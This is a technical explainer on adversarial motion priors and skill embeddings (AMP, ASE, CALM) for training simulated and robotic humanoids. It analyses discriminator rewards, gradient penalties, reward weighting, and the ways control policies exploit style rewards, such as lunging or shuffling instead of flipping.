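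The reward for a movement falls as the policy overuses it, as long as the discriminator keeps training. This is the method's main protection against gaming. If the policy finds a strange movement that the discriminator scores as human, it will produce that movement more often. The discriminator will then train on many examples of the movement labelled −1, and the reward will drop, whereas a frozen discriminator would keep giving the same reward.

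If only the style reward counted and the policy could produce any mix of movements, it would shift towards whichever movements earned a higher reward until they all earned the same. That happens only when the policy performs each movement as often as the reference data does, so in this idealised case the method still matches distributions. Peng and colleagues cite a theorem by Mao and colleagues to the same effect, which says that least-squares training minimises the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes a generator trained towards a discriminator output of 0, and AMP's reward is highest at 1.

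The upper limit on the AMP reward makes it safer than GAIL's against discriminator errors, but it also weakens the incentive to learn motions the policy has neglected. In the earlier example of a policy that only walks when half the data is hopping, walking earns 0.56 per step and a good hop would earn nearly 1, less than twice as much. Under GAIL, the reward for the missing hop has no upper limit.

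In practice, the discriminator has no access to these frequencies and only estimates their ratio. The largest dataset in the 2021 experiments had 56 clips lasting 434 seconds, or about 13,000 transitions at 30 per second, and a simulated body will never repeat one of them exactly.

### The gradient penalty

One way to keep that estimate well behaved is a third term in the discriminator's loss:

$$\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left\|\nabla_\phi D(\phi)\right\|^2\right], \qquad \phi = (\Phi(s), \Phi(s')), \quad w^{\text{gp}} = 10$$

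The gradient $\nabla_\phi D$ describes how fast the discriminator's output changes with the features. The term penalises any nonzero gradient at the reference transitions, so training flattens the discriminator there.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a simple example to show what goes wrong without a gradient penalty. All the real data lies at 0 on a line, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x) = \psi x$. If the generator's point is to the right of 0, the discriminator learns to give higher scores further left, and the generator moves left. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, the correct answer, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side. The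 paper proves that with very small training steps $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the pair circles the solution forever. Adding a penalty on the slope makes training converge.

For a humanoid, the point on the line might be how far the knee bends in each step. If the policy bends the knee too much, the discriminator learns to score smaller bends higher, and it may keep doing so after the policy has reached the human angle.

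A weight of 10 makes the penalty strong. A discriminator that outputs 0 for everything has a classification loss of 2, and a perfect one has a loss of 0, so separating the two kinds of motion can reduce the loss by at most 2. A typical slope of 0.63 per unit of the features at the reference data already adds that much to the loss, since $5 \times 0.63^2 \approx 2$. A steeper typical slope there would add more than better classification could remove, but the penalty does not restrict the slope elsewhere.

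Mescheder and colleagues also proved convergence for more general networks when the penalty applies only to real data, as it does in AMP. The proof assumes that training starts near the solution and that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, but a simulated humanoid cannot reproduce motion capture exactly. The proof's generator also follows the discriminator's gradient directly, while an AMP policy receives only a number for each step. The theory therefore explains why the penalty might help AMP but does not guarantee that it will.

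A second argument for the penalty fits reinforcement learning better. If the discriminator is steep, two almost identical movements can earn very different rewards, which makes it harder to learn which actions helped. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that adversarial imitation performed well only if the learned reward changed gradually between nearby inputs. Its experiments used algorithms that learn from old data as well as new, unlike the one in AMP. But Peng and colleagues' own tests also found the penalty to be the most important of the components they removed.

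Because of this flatness, a small departure from the clips, such as one forced by a difference in leg length, also reduces the policy's reward only slightly. A small fault should have the same effect, so the penalty probably makes the prior less sensitive to slightly unnatural movement. The penalty also prevents a trained discriminator from reproducing the values in the table exactly.

### One round of training

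Training proceeds in rounds, as in GAIL, except that the discriminator scores the new transitions before its own update. In each round the policy acts for 4,096 steps, a little over two minutes of movement, and each gradient step of the discriminator uses 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the policy. Peng and colleagues trained each policy for 100 to 300 million steps, or roughly 24,000 to 73,000 rounds and 39 to 116 days of simulated movement. This took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

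The discriminator trains on policy transitions from a replay buffer, which holds 100,000 transitions from about the last 24 rounds. Without the buffer, the discriminator could overfit to the latest batch and stop detecting the faults of earlier policies. Because the buffer spans many rounds, $p_{\text{policy}}$ in the formulas is an average over recent policies. The reward for a newly discovered trick therefore takes time to fall, and a trick that the policy has abandoned keeps a low reward for a while.

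As in DeepMimic, each episode starts at a random point in the reference motion, which here can come from any of the clips. Peng and colleagues explained in 2018 that a policy that always starts a backflip from standing must master the jump before it can practise the landing, and until it can land, jumping only lowers its return. Starting in mid-air lets it learn the landing first. Random starts also expose the policy to high-reward states that it might never reach by chance.

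An episode now ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. This rule discourages falls and keeps the data useful, since most of the data from early in training would otherwise show a character struggling on the floor. Peng and colleagues switched the rule off for rolling and for getting up after a fall.

Trackers can use a stricter rule that ends the episode when the character strays too far from the clip. AMP can't use this rule because its policy isn't tied to a particular frame. In *MimicKit*, a software library that includes both methods, Peng (2025) identifies AMP's tendency to settle on mediocre solutions as its key drawback on difficult, fast movements. The lack of this termination rule is one plausible reason.

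The policy update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected return, and PPO compares the result of each action with that estimate. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, here 2%, in one update. The discount factor for tasks is 0.99, which halves the weight of a reward 2.3 seconds away. When the only aim is to imitate one clip, a factor of 0.95 worked better, which halves the weight of a reward less than half a second away.

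### A price on unnatural movement

PPO optimizes the total reward, so the policy can give up some style reward for task reward whenever doing so raises the total. The prior therefore discourages unnatural movement but doesn't prevent it.

Suppose that a character can reach its target by walking or by lunging, with these invented average rewards per step:

| Movement | Task reward | Style reward | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.9 (task) and 0.1 (style) |
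|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.615 |
| Lunge | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.885 |

The walk scores higher with equal weights, but the lunge scores higher once the task's share of the weight exceeds about 0.56. With weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, the lunge scores much higher. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) used these weights for the AMP-style policies that it compared with its own method.

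A better discriminator would not solve this. The lunge's style reward might fall from 0.30 to 0 as the lunge became more common, but its total reward would still be 0.855 with the second pair of weights. A discriminator can at most reduce the style reward to 0. For a walk with a style reward of 0.75, that lowers the total by 0.075 per step after weighting, which a gain of just over 0.08 in task reward offsets.

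Equal weights are not completely safe either, because the policy maximises the return over the whole episode. In the example, the lunge earns 0.05 less per step, so ten steps of it lower the return by about 0.48 after discounting. Suppose the lunge also leaves the character in a better position, so that each of the next 50 steps earns an extra 0.05 in task reward. After weighting and discounting, this adds about 0.89, so the policy gets a higher return by lunging first and then walking naturally. A style reward is therefore least able to prevent gaming that takes the form of short bursts of unnatural movement at decisive moments.

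A strict constraint on style could leave a character unable to recover from an unusual stumble, because it could not depart from the clips. Researchers who have replaced the fixed weights have mostly been concerned with the task. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and He, 2025) constrains task performance to stay near its optimum, and the policy imitates the clips only as far as that allows. This suits clips that are incomplete or unrealistic, but it would not stop the lunge if lunging is the only way to get close to the best task score. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adjusts the balance between the two rewards during training, but the policy can still give up style reward to gain task reward.

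### What two successive states leave out

A lunge loses some style reward, but other faults may lose none because they don't show up in a single transition, which is a pair of states 33 milliseconds apart. A transition is enough to reveal flailing and vibration, however. A flailing arm has unusual speeds and positions at almost every moment, and a trembling joint reverses its velocity between one state and the next, which rarely happens in human movement.

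Forces are harder to detect. The simulator in the 2021 experiments took 40 physics steps between one state and the next, so the spike of force from a hard landing could begin and end between them. When both feet are on the ground, the legs can also push against each other without visibly moving. Designers of real robots often handle forces separately. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) combined a motion prior with hand-written rewards for the force, angle and height of the feet, to protect the shells on an entertainment robot.

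*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the discriminator's inputs to the velocity of the centre of mass, the angular momentum, the contact forces and the timing of contacts. It kept the least-squares loss and the shape of the reward. The reference data came from a simplified physical model of walking and running. In simulation, after a push that changed its velocity by 3 m/s, a humanoid trained with ADP stayed up in 91.4% of trials, compared with 73.4% for AMP, and recovered in about half the time. The effects of a sideways push reached half their full size after 20 milliseconds in the new features, compared with 160 milliseconds in joint angles and velocities.

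The comparison is weaker evidence against AMP than it looks, because the AMP policy learned from motion derived from the same simplified model rather than from good recordings of people. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their prior does nothing to make joint movements look natural. Still, the experiment shows that a discriminator trained on joint movement misses information that matters for balance.

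The discriminator also can't detect repetition over longer periods, because it scores each transition separately. A recorded walking cycle in DeepMimic lasted 1.26 seconds, or about 38 transitions. The discriminator can learn how common each transition is, but not the order in which they occur. A character could walk in circles, or switch between walking and jogging every second, and lose style reward only during the few transitions where it switches. The humanoid that Merel and colleagues trained to get up, fall over and get up again earned most of its reward this way.

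Longer windows help up to a point, because they reveal more faults but also give the discriminator more irrelevant differences to use. With the force and momentum features, Lee and colleagues' humanoid survived the push in 28.1% of trials when the window was one step long, 49.2% with four steps, 91.4% with eight and only 33.6% with sixteen. They attribute the drop at sixteen to the larger input and to small differences in timing between the simplified model and the simulated robot, which a long window can overemphasise. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the discriminator five successive states, while *DAMP* still uses two.

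The length of the window also affects which faults matter. In *AMOR* (2025), a policy adjusted the weights of several tracking rewards to satisfy a discriminator. The policy put more weight on velocities when the discriminator received two frames, and more on the legs and feet when it received 30, though the paper warns that it is difficult to draw conclusions from this.

If the features describe only the body, the discriminator cannot identify the purpose of a movement, however long the window. Walking away from the target gets the same style reward as walking towards it, and so does walking into a wall, until the collision disturbs the gait. The task reward has to correct such errors and may not cover all of them. A designer can give the prior some information about the situation by dividing up the clips. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), which trains a robot to avoid flying objects, uses 90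 clips of people dodging and four discriminators, one each for left, right, forward and backward. At every step, the desired escape direction determines which discriminator computes the reward, so a graceful dodge to the left gets little reward when the robot should be going right.

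## What the 2021 experiments prevented and what they let through

Peng and colleagues tested their method mainly on a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom. They used a separate set of clips for each style, and the largest set was the 434 seconds of mixed locomotion. The tasks included following a commanded heading and speed, reaching a location, dribbling a ball and hitting a target. For each pairing of task and clips, they trained three policies from different random seeds and averaged the task return over 32 episodes per policy. Returns were scaled so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest. Training can be unstable with this method and three runs are few, so small differences between the averages mean little.

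### Policies trained without motion data

For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained policies on the task reward alone. These policies achieved task returns comparable to AMP's, so the style reward barely reduced task performance. Because the returns were similar, they could not be used to tell which policies moved naturally. For that, Peng and colleagues relied on their videos, in which the policies trained without motion data moved unnaturally and the AMP policies looked lifelike.

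The central claim about naturalness therefore rests on people watching the results. Watching is enough to catch gross faults such as flailing, but a video does not show how often a fault occurs over many episodes or how hard the feet strike the ground. Ratings from viewers who did not know which method they were watching, and measurements of energy use, would have strengthened the comparison.

A third kind of policy in the same comparison was trained in two stages. A low-level policy first learned to track the clips, with each short stretch of movement represented by a code. A high-level policy then learned the task by choosing codes, with no further reward for style. The resulting movement also looked far more natural than that of policies trained without motion data. However, the high-level policy could choose codes unlike any used to train the low-level policy, which could produce unnatural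 movement. AMP is less prone to this problem because its style reward still applies while the policy learns the task.

### How the clips limit the task

The clearest measurements of what the prior prevents come from the heading task. The character had to move in a commanded direction $d^*$ at a commanded speed $v^*$, with the reward

$$r_t = \exp\left(-0.25\,(v^* - d^*\cdot \dot x_t^{\text{com}})^2\right)$$

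Unlike the reward for walking to a target, this one also falls if the character moves too fast.

| Reference data | Commanded speed | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed locomotion | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.90 |
| Running only | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.46 |
| Stealthy walk | 1 m/s | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 1 m/s | 0.94 |

With mixed clips, the character walked at low speeds and ran at high ones. With walking clips alone, it could not keep up with the faster commands. The formula gives an idea of how badly it did, since a character that always moved at 1.1 m/s in the right direction, whatever the command, would have an average score of about 0.47. The zombie walk scored highest, but only because Peng and colleagues set a target speed that suited that gait.

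The walking result is surprising because the reward weights alone don't explain it. When the command is 5 m/s, walking at 1.1 m/s earns a task reward of only 0.02. With a style reward of 0.75 and both weights at 0.5, the total is 0.39 per step. Running at exactly 5 m/s would earn 0.50 even if the discriminator gave it nothing for style. The policy should therefore have abandoned the walking style at the highest speeds, but a return of 0.46 implies that it rarely did.

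The policy probably never found a way to run. Getting from walking to running would have required clumsy movements that earned little task or style reward. Because there were no running clips, no episode started in the middle of a run either. If this is right, some of the protection existed because running was hard to discover, and a training algorithm that explored better might have removed that part.

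Whether such a limit is helpful or harmful depends on what the designer wanted, as it did with gaming. The walking clips worked for an animator who needs a character that only ever walks, since the policy stayed in style even though it gave up a large part of the task return. But if the character has to reach 5 m/s, the clips are the wrong specification, and the prior discourages a good solution. Style lowered the return on other tasks too. When a zombie walk replaced the mixed locomotion clips, the return fell from 0.63 to 0.50 for reaching a location and from 0.78 to 0.60 for dribbling.

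More clips would remedy this, but they are not always easy to get. In *Advancing Research in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a 2021 interview for the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Peng said that public motion data were still fairly limited, particularly for athletic movements such as martial arts. Preparing the datasets had taken a large part of the project's time.

### Useful departures from the clips

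The prior allows some movements that nobody recorded. To hit a distant target, the character learned to walk up to it and then punch, although each clip showed only walking or only punching. The change from walking to punching lowers the style reward only slightly because it takes up just a few transitions.

Combining two skills at once is harder for the discriminator to handle, because every transition then differs from the data. Peng and colleagues tested this with a character that had to walk in a given direction while waving a hand at a given height. Trained on separate clips of walking and waving, it learned to do both together. With only the waving clips it moved with a clumsy shuffle, and with only the walking clips it ignored the waving part of the task. The shuffle illustrates how a prior gives little guidance about movements that its clips don't cover, while the task reward still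 drives the policy to find some way of moving.

In the most striking departure from the reference data, a humanoid that fell forwards tucked its body into a roll, which got it back on its feet sooner. Its reference data included clips of getting up, but none showed this roll. A strict tracker would have had no clip to follow at that point, so this is an advantage of scoring style loosely.

The roll is also uncomfortably similar to the short bursts of unnatural movement that a weighted sum of rewards can encourage. People approve of it because it looks like something an athlete might do, but the reward has no term for that judgement. A discriminator might well score a graceful roll above an ugly lunge, but only if the roll's individual transitions resemble the data more closely.

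### Measuring the imitation of a single clip

Peng and colleagues also trained policies on single clips with no task reward, which let them compare AMP with the tracking method of 2018. Their measure was the pose error, the average distance between the character's joints and the recorded person's:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|(x_t^j - x_t^{\text{root}}) - (\hat x_t^j - \hat x_t^{\text{root}})\right\|$$

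where $N$ is the number of joints, $x^j$ is the position of joint $j$, and the hats mark the clip. Subtracting the position of the pelvis, $x^{\text{root}}$, means that the character's location in the world does not count.

An AMP policy is not synchronized with the reference clip, so a frame-by-frame comparison would count errors even in a perfect walk that was half a step behind. Peng and colleagues therefore first aligned the movements with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the timing of two sequences, without changing the order of their frames, to minimize the total error between matched frames.

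| Clip | Error with tracking (m) | Error with AMP (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Cartwheel | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Spin-kick | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| Roll | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| Backflip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Side flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Front flip | 0.278 | 0.425 |

Tracking was usually more accurate than AMP, as expected, because its reward measures accuracy, but AMP did better on the side flip. AMP's average error of three to nine centimetres, across motions from walking to spin-kicks, is small for a humanoid 1.62 metres tall, and AMP achieved it without a hand-written similarity formula.

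The measure is lenient in ways that a policy could exploit. Time warping hides errors in speed, and subtracting the pelvis position hides feet sliding along the floor. A joint that trembles by a degree or two hardly changes the average. So a low error shows that the character goes through the right poses in the right order, but it can't rule out vibration or excessive force. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods without time alignment and with the pelvis position included. AMP looked much worse in that comparison, and its side flip had a larger error than tracking's.

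### The front flip that became a shuffle

The front flip had by far the largest error of the humanoid's clips, at 0.425 metres. The character shuffled forwards instead of flipping, which Peng and colleagues say it did to avoid falling. They call this a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that any small change would make worse, even though a very different behaviour would be better.

This suggests survival bias, the preference for longer episodes that comes with a reward that is never negative, though this is an interpretation that the 2021 paper does not test. An episode ended when anything but the feet touched the ground, and the discount factor for single clips was 0.95. Suppose that half of the clip's transitions show the person on their feet, and that the policy reproduces only those. With a perfect discriminator, each transition would then earn a reward of 0.56, and shuffling indefinitely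 would have a discounted return of about 11.2. A jump that ended in a fall after 25 steps, or 0.83 seconds, would have to average 0.78 per step to match that. Even perfect imitation earns only 0.75 per step, and an early attempt at the jump would surely earn less.

A complete flip followed by more flips would earn 0.75 per step and a return of 15, so the shuffle is not the best available behaviour even under the style reward. It is near-gaming because the policy collects part of the reward without the risk of attempting the intended movement, which would earn more.

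The calculation also shows why the discount factor matters. If falling did nothing except lower the reward per step, the failed jump would need to average only 0.56. With a factor of 0.99, as in the task experiments, it would need about 2.5, which is impossible because the reward never exceeds 1. The shorter horizon therefore considerably weakens survival bias but doesn't remove it.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, showed that with an idealised discriminator that rewards only expert actions, an agent gets more reward from looping just short of the goal than from finishing whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.618. AMP's discount factor is well above that, but the result applies only loosely because completing a front flip does not end the episode.

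There are good reasons to doubt that survival bias is the whole explanation. The character learned the backflip and the side flip, which had the same kind of reward and also risk a fall. The front flip also seems unusually hard. It had the largest tracking error in the table, and in the 2018 experiments by Peng and colleagues it scored 0.485, the lowest of any humanoid skill, compared with 0.985 for the walk. Random starts should also have helped with the landing.

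Tracking also uses a reward that is never negative, but a tracker that stays on its feet earns less reward whenever the clip shows the person upside down. An AMP policy can earn reward for resembling the start and end of the clip at any time and for any length of time.

Evidence from a different method suggests that synchronising the policy with the clip isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues built a discriminator that scores the difference between the character's state and the matching frame of the clip. Its reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. In their comparison, they did not end episodes when the pose strayed from the clip, and their character learned to stand on the ground instead of performing the full side flip. They note that earlier methods deal with such failures by ending the episode early. The character then can't keep collecting reward by standing still.

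Survival bias therefore probably contributes to the shuffle, along with the difficulty of the flip and the lack of synchronisation. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the experiment with the learned reward that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed for the time after an episode ends. If the character still shuffled, the bias could not be the main cause.

### What happened without velocities or the gradient penalty

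On the roll, a policy without velocity features held a fixed pose on the ground because the discriminator had too little information. During a roll the body stays tucked, and the joint angles may change little from one state to the next. The recorded roll lasts 2.02 seconds, so the body turns about six degrees between states, and a foot half a metre from the pelvis moves about five centimetres. Without velocities, that small shift is most of what distinguishes rolling from lying still in a tucked pose. Survival bias cannot explain the failure, because Peng and colleagues did not end episodes on ground contact for this skill, so lying still did not make an episode longer.

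This is the closest the policy came to simply gaming the discriminator in the 2021 experiments. It stayed still, which scored well on the features the discriminator received but didn't reproduce the movement in the clip. A sufficiently sensitive discriminator could have worked out the velocity from the two poses, but the gradient penalty may have made such a small difference harder to detect. Adding velocities to the features made the difference much larger and mostly solved the problem.

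Removing the gradient penalty caused a different kind of trouble. Performance fluctuated strongly during training, many skills took longer to learn, and the final policies had visible artefacts. Peng and colleagues measured the fluctuations but again judged the artefacts by video. The likely cause is that a steep discriminator rewards small, irrelevant changes in movement, and the changes it rewards shift as it trains. The policy adapts to these shifts, and any quirk it has when training stops remains in the final movement. This seems to be gaming only in a weak sense, because the policy exploits short-lived errors and may never settle on one.

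A later experiment shows how unsteady such a reward can be even when the movement does not change. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) trained an AMP humanoid to walk, stopped updating the policy at various points, and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's scores for the unchanging policy varied widely, and their range depended heavily on when the policy updates had stopped. This discriminator used a logarithmic loss instead of the squared errors of 2021, so it may not have behaved exactly like the original.

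### Mode collapse

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that AMP is prone to mode collapse when the set of clips is large and varied, and that the policy may then ignore behaviours better suited to the task. Ma, who led the work with Peng, told SIGGRAPH that training the adversarial networks was the hardest part of the project, and that mode collapse was a well-known reason. They had to try various ways to stabilise the training.

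Collapse is less of a danger when the task rewards more than one gait, as the heading task did. Its commands ranged from 1 to 5 m/s, so a policy that only walked or only ran would have lost a lot of task reward, and the mixed clips did produce both gaits. If a character can complete a task by walking, the task reward gives it no such reason to learn the running clips, and the style reward, which has an upper limit, may be too weak a reason by itself. Adding clips therefore widens the range of movements the prior permits, but it does not ensure that the policy learns more of them.

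## Adversarial skill embeddings and the loss of variety, from 2022

An AMP policy learns a single task, and each new task requires training from scratch. A character that can already walk to a target has to relearn walking before it can learn to strike one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) avoided this with adversarial skill embeddings (ASE), a method that divides training into two stages. A low-level policy first learns many skills from a large collection of clips, without any task. For each new task, a high-level policy then learns which skills to use and when. Mode collapse does more harm here than in AMP, because a skill that the low-level policy fails to learn is unavailable for every later task.

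### A low-level policy driven by a code

The low-level policy receives the state of the body and a code $z$, a list of 64 numbers. One code might make the character run and another might make it swing a sword. Training draws the codes at random, and the policy learns its own mapping from codes to movements.

Every code has length 1, so the codes lie on the surface of a sphere. This makes the high-level policy less likely to choose codes unlike any that the low-level policy was trained on. Choosing such codes was a weakness of the two-stage policies in the 2021 AMP experiments.

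Pre-training maximises

$$-D_{\text{JS}}\left(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^{\mathcal M}(s,s')\right) + \beta\, I(s,s';z\mid\pi)$$

where $d^\pi$ and $d^{\mathcal M}$ are the distributions of state transitions in the policy's motion and in the clips. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL also minimises. It compares the clips with the policy's motion under all codes taken together, so in theory it already requires every skill in the data. In practice, a policy can still settle on a few. The mutual information $I$, which measures how much a transition reveals about the code that produced it, is there to prevent this. It can be written as

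$$I(s,s';z\mid\pi) = H(z) - H(z\mid s,s',\pi)$$

where the entropy $H$ is a measure of uncertainty. $H(z)$ is fixed because training draws codes evenly from the sphere. Maximising $I$ therefore means making the code easy to recover from the movement. Since nobody can compute the remaining entropy exactly, a second network, the encoder $q$, learns to estimate the code from a transition. The policy's reward is

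$$r_t = -\log\left(1 - D(s_t,s_{t+1})\right) + \beta \log q(z_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1})$$

Apart from a constant, $\log q$ is the dot product of the true code and the encoder's estimate, both of length 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, this part of the reward ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If the character stood idle whatever the code, the encoder could do no better than chance, and this part of the reward would average 0. If the encoder can recover the code perfectly from the movement, it is 0.5, which is substantial compared with the 0.69 that the discriminator gives for a perfect match with the data.

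The encoder reward discourages the policy from doing the same thing for every code, but the differences need not be large. In principle, a policy could earn much of this reward by standing idle with its arms held slightly differently for each code.

Peng and colleagues also found that the policy could become unresponsive. It chose a behaviour from the code at the start of an episode and then ignored any new code. They therefore changed the code during training, after anything from 1 to 150 steps, and added a diversity term to the policy's updates:

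$$-w_{\text{div}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_1)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_2)\right)}{0.5\,(1 - z_1\cdot z_2)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The numerator measures how differently the policy acts in the same state under two codes, and the denominator measures how far apart the codes are. The penalty is zero when the two are equal, so the policy's actions should differ more when the codes are farther apart.

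The required difference is small, however. Two random codes on a 64-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, which makes the denominator about 0.5. With the policy's exploration noise variance of 0.0025, the penalty disappears when the two average actions are 0.05 apart, measured over all 31 numbers in an action together. That distance equals one standard deviation of the noise in any single number. The term stops the policy from ignoring the code, but it does not force two codes to produce recognisably different skills at any given moment.

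### How much of the data the policy covers

The humanoid character had 37 degrees of freedom and carried a sword and shield. Its reference data consisted of 187 clips of walking, running and gladiator-style fighting, about 30 minutes in all. Training the low-level policy on over 10 billion samples, roughly ten years of simulated movement, took about ten days on one graphics processor running 4,096 simulations in parallel.

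To measure variety, Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories from random codes. They matched each transition to the clip containing the most similar transition, then assigned the whole trajectory to the clip with the most matches. ASE's trajectories matched many different clips. When they removed both the encoder reward and the diversity term, a large share of the trajectories matched a single clip of the character standing idle. This is understandable, because idle standing is easy to learn and many of the clips start and end in similar poses.

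They also tested whether the character could move from one skill to another. The policy followed one random code for 150 to 200 steps and a second for the rest of the trajectory, and they matched each part to a clip. ASE produced transitions between about 10% of all possible pairs of clips, and the versions without the encoder reward or the diversity term produced substantially fewer.

The 10% presumably refers to pairs among the 50 most frequently matched clips, which Peng and colleagues plotted, because about 1,000 trajectories with one pair each could show at most 3% of the 34,969 ordered pairs that all 187 clips allow. The 50 clips form 2,500 pairs, and a policy equally likely to produce any of these would have shown about 33% of them in 1,000 trajectories. ASE showed less than a third of that, even though the test probably left out the clips that it reproduced least often.

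The matching also assigns every trajectory to some clip, however poor the resemblance, so a clumsy half-swing still counts as a sword swing if no other clip is closer. The test can reveal lost variety, but it does not show that the movements are good. Peng and colleagues themselves concluded that ASE remained prone to mode collapse and could not capture the full variety of a large dataset.

### Higher returns from unnatural movement

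The high-level policy chooses a new code six times a second, and the low-level policy turns it into joint targets. At the start of training, the high-level policy should try many different skills. Its raw output therefore starts as a random point near the centre of the sphere, and the system scales it to length 1, so every direction is about equally likely. As training moves the average output away from the centre, the choices become more consistent.

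Peng and colleagues compared this with policies trained from scratch on the task reward alone. The five tasks were Reach (place the tip of the sword at a point), Speed (move at a commanded speed), Steering (walk one way while facing another), Location (get to a location) and Strike (knock over a target). Returns range from 0 to 1.

| Task | From scratch | ASE without encoder reward or diversity term | ASE without encoder reward | ASE without diversity term | ASE |
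|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Speed | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Steering | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Location | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Strike | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The policies trained from scratch beat ASE on every task except Reach, often by moving unnaturally. In Location and Strike, their characters threw themselves towards the target with energetic, erratic movements. A character that arrives sooner collects more of the Location reward, as with the 2021 reward for walking to a target.

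The Reach task requires precision more than speed. The character must balance while guiding a sword tip to within centimetres of a point, and flailing does not help. ASE started with balance and coordinated postures already learned, while the policies trained from scratch had to discover them, and their results varied widely between runs.

A higher return can therefore reflect either more skill or more gaming of the reward. Return measures competence better when the policies being compared are under similar restrictions on how they move. On Location, for example, the gap between 0.25 and 0.45 probably reflects the larger repertoire that the encoder reward gave the low-level policy. The gap between 0.45 and 0.67 combines whatever ASE still lacks with whatever return only unnatural movement could achieve, and the experiment provides no way to separate the two.

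The Speed results also show that a policy can retain skills even when its behavior collapses under random codes. Without the encoder reward and the diversity term, random codes often made the character stand idle, yet the policy still scored 0.87. Commands ranged from 0 to 7 m/s, so a character that always stood still would score only about 0.25. The high-level policy must therefore have found the codes that made the character run.

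The Strike task also needed a hand-written rule that ended the episode if anything but the sword touched the target. Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) explain in *CALM* that the rule keeps the character from simply crashing into the target. A style reward alone might allow that, just as it would allow the character to walk into a wall.

### Jitter from switching between natural skills

A sequence of codes may produce unnatural motion even if each code produces a natural skill. If the high-level policy changes the code drastically from one decision to the next, the character starts one skill after another without finishing any, and its motion jitters. The low-level policy does not prevent this, since it follows whatever code it receives. Choosing codes six times a second instead of thirty reduces the problem, because each code then lasts for five steps.

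Peng and colleagues also reused the discriminator from pre-training as a style reward for the high-level policy:

$$r_t = 0.9\, r^G_t - 0.1\,\log\left(1 - D(s_t,s_{t+1})\right)$$

An abrupt change of skill shows up in the joint velocities, which the discriminator receives. In the paper's videos, the character jittered and made other unnecessary movements without this term, and moved much more smoothly with it.

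The weight of 0.1 makes this a mild deterrent, as it did for the lunge. If rapid switching lowers the discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.1, a gain of 0.065 in task reward offsets the loss. The low-level policy is mainly responsible for keeping the movement natural, while the style reward discourages awkward transitions that bring little benefit.

The reused discriminator is frozen, so new tasks need no motion data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that policies often exploit the errors of a frozen discriminator, but argue that the low-level policy restricts the character's movements enough to largely eliminate this. This is plausible because a high-level policy that can only choose skills has fewer ways to reach the strange states in which a discriminator is likely to be wrong. But they compared a frozen discriminator only with having none, and judged the result from videos. A comparison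 with a discriminator that kept training would have tested the claim more directly. *RoboStriker* (2026), a system for humanoid boxing, freezes the low-level network but trains a discriminator on the movement that the high-level policy produces, so it does not rely on the argument.

The low-level policy did not always move naturally either, and still produced occasional jitter and sudden jerks. It learned to get up after falls because one training episode in ten started with the character in a random fallen position. In 500 trials with pushes of 500 to 1,000 newtons, it recovered from every fall, but some recoveries were overly energetic spins and flips. No clip showed anyone getting up, so the discriminator had little basis for scoring a human way of getting up higher than any other.

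### A separate target for every code

ASE's discriminator tests only whether a movement could have come from the dataset, so idle standing passes whatever the code is. *PADL* (2023), which controls characters through language, also gave the discriminator the code. The discriminator then tests whether a transition comes from the clip that the code represents, so idle standing receives little reward when the code represents a kick.

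Tessler and colleagues did this without text labels. In their method, conditional adversarial latent models (CALM), an encoder turns a two-second piece of a clip, $M$, into a code on the sphere, $z = E(M)$. This reverses the order in ASE, where training starts from a random code and the encoder has to recover it from the policy's movement. CALM's objective is

$$\max_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[D_{\text{JS}}\left(d^\pi(s,s'\mid z = E(M))\,\|\,d^M(s,s')\right)\right]$$

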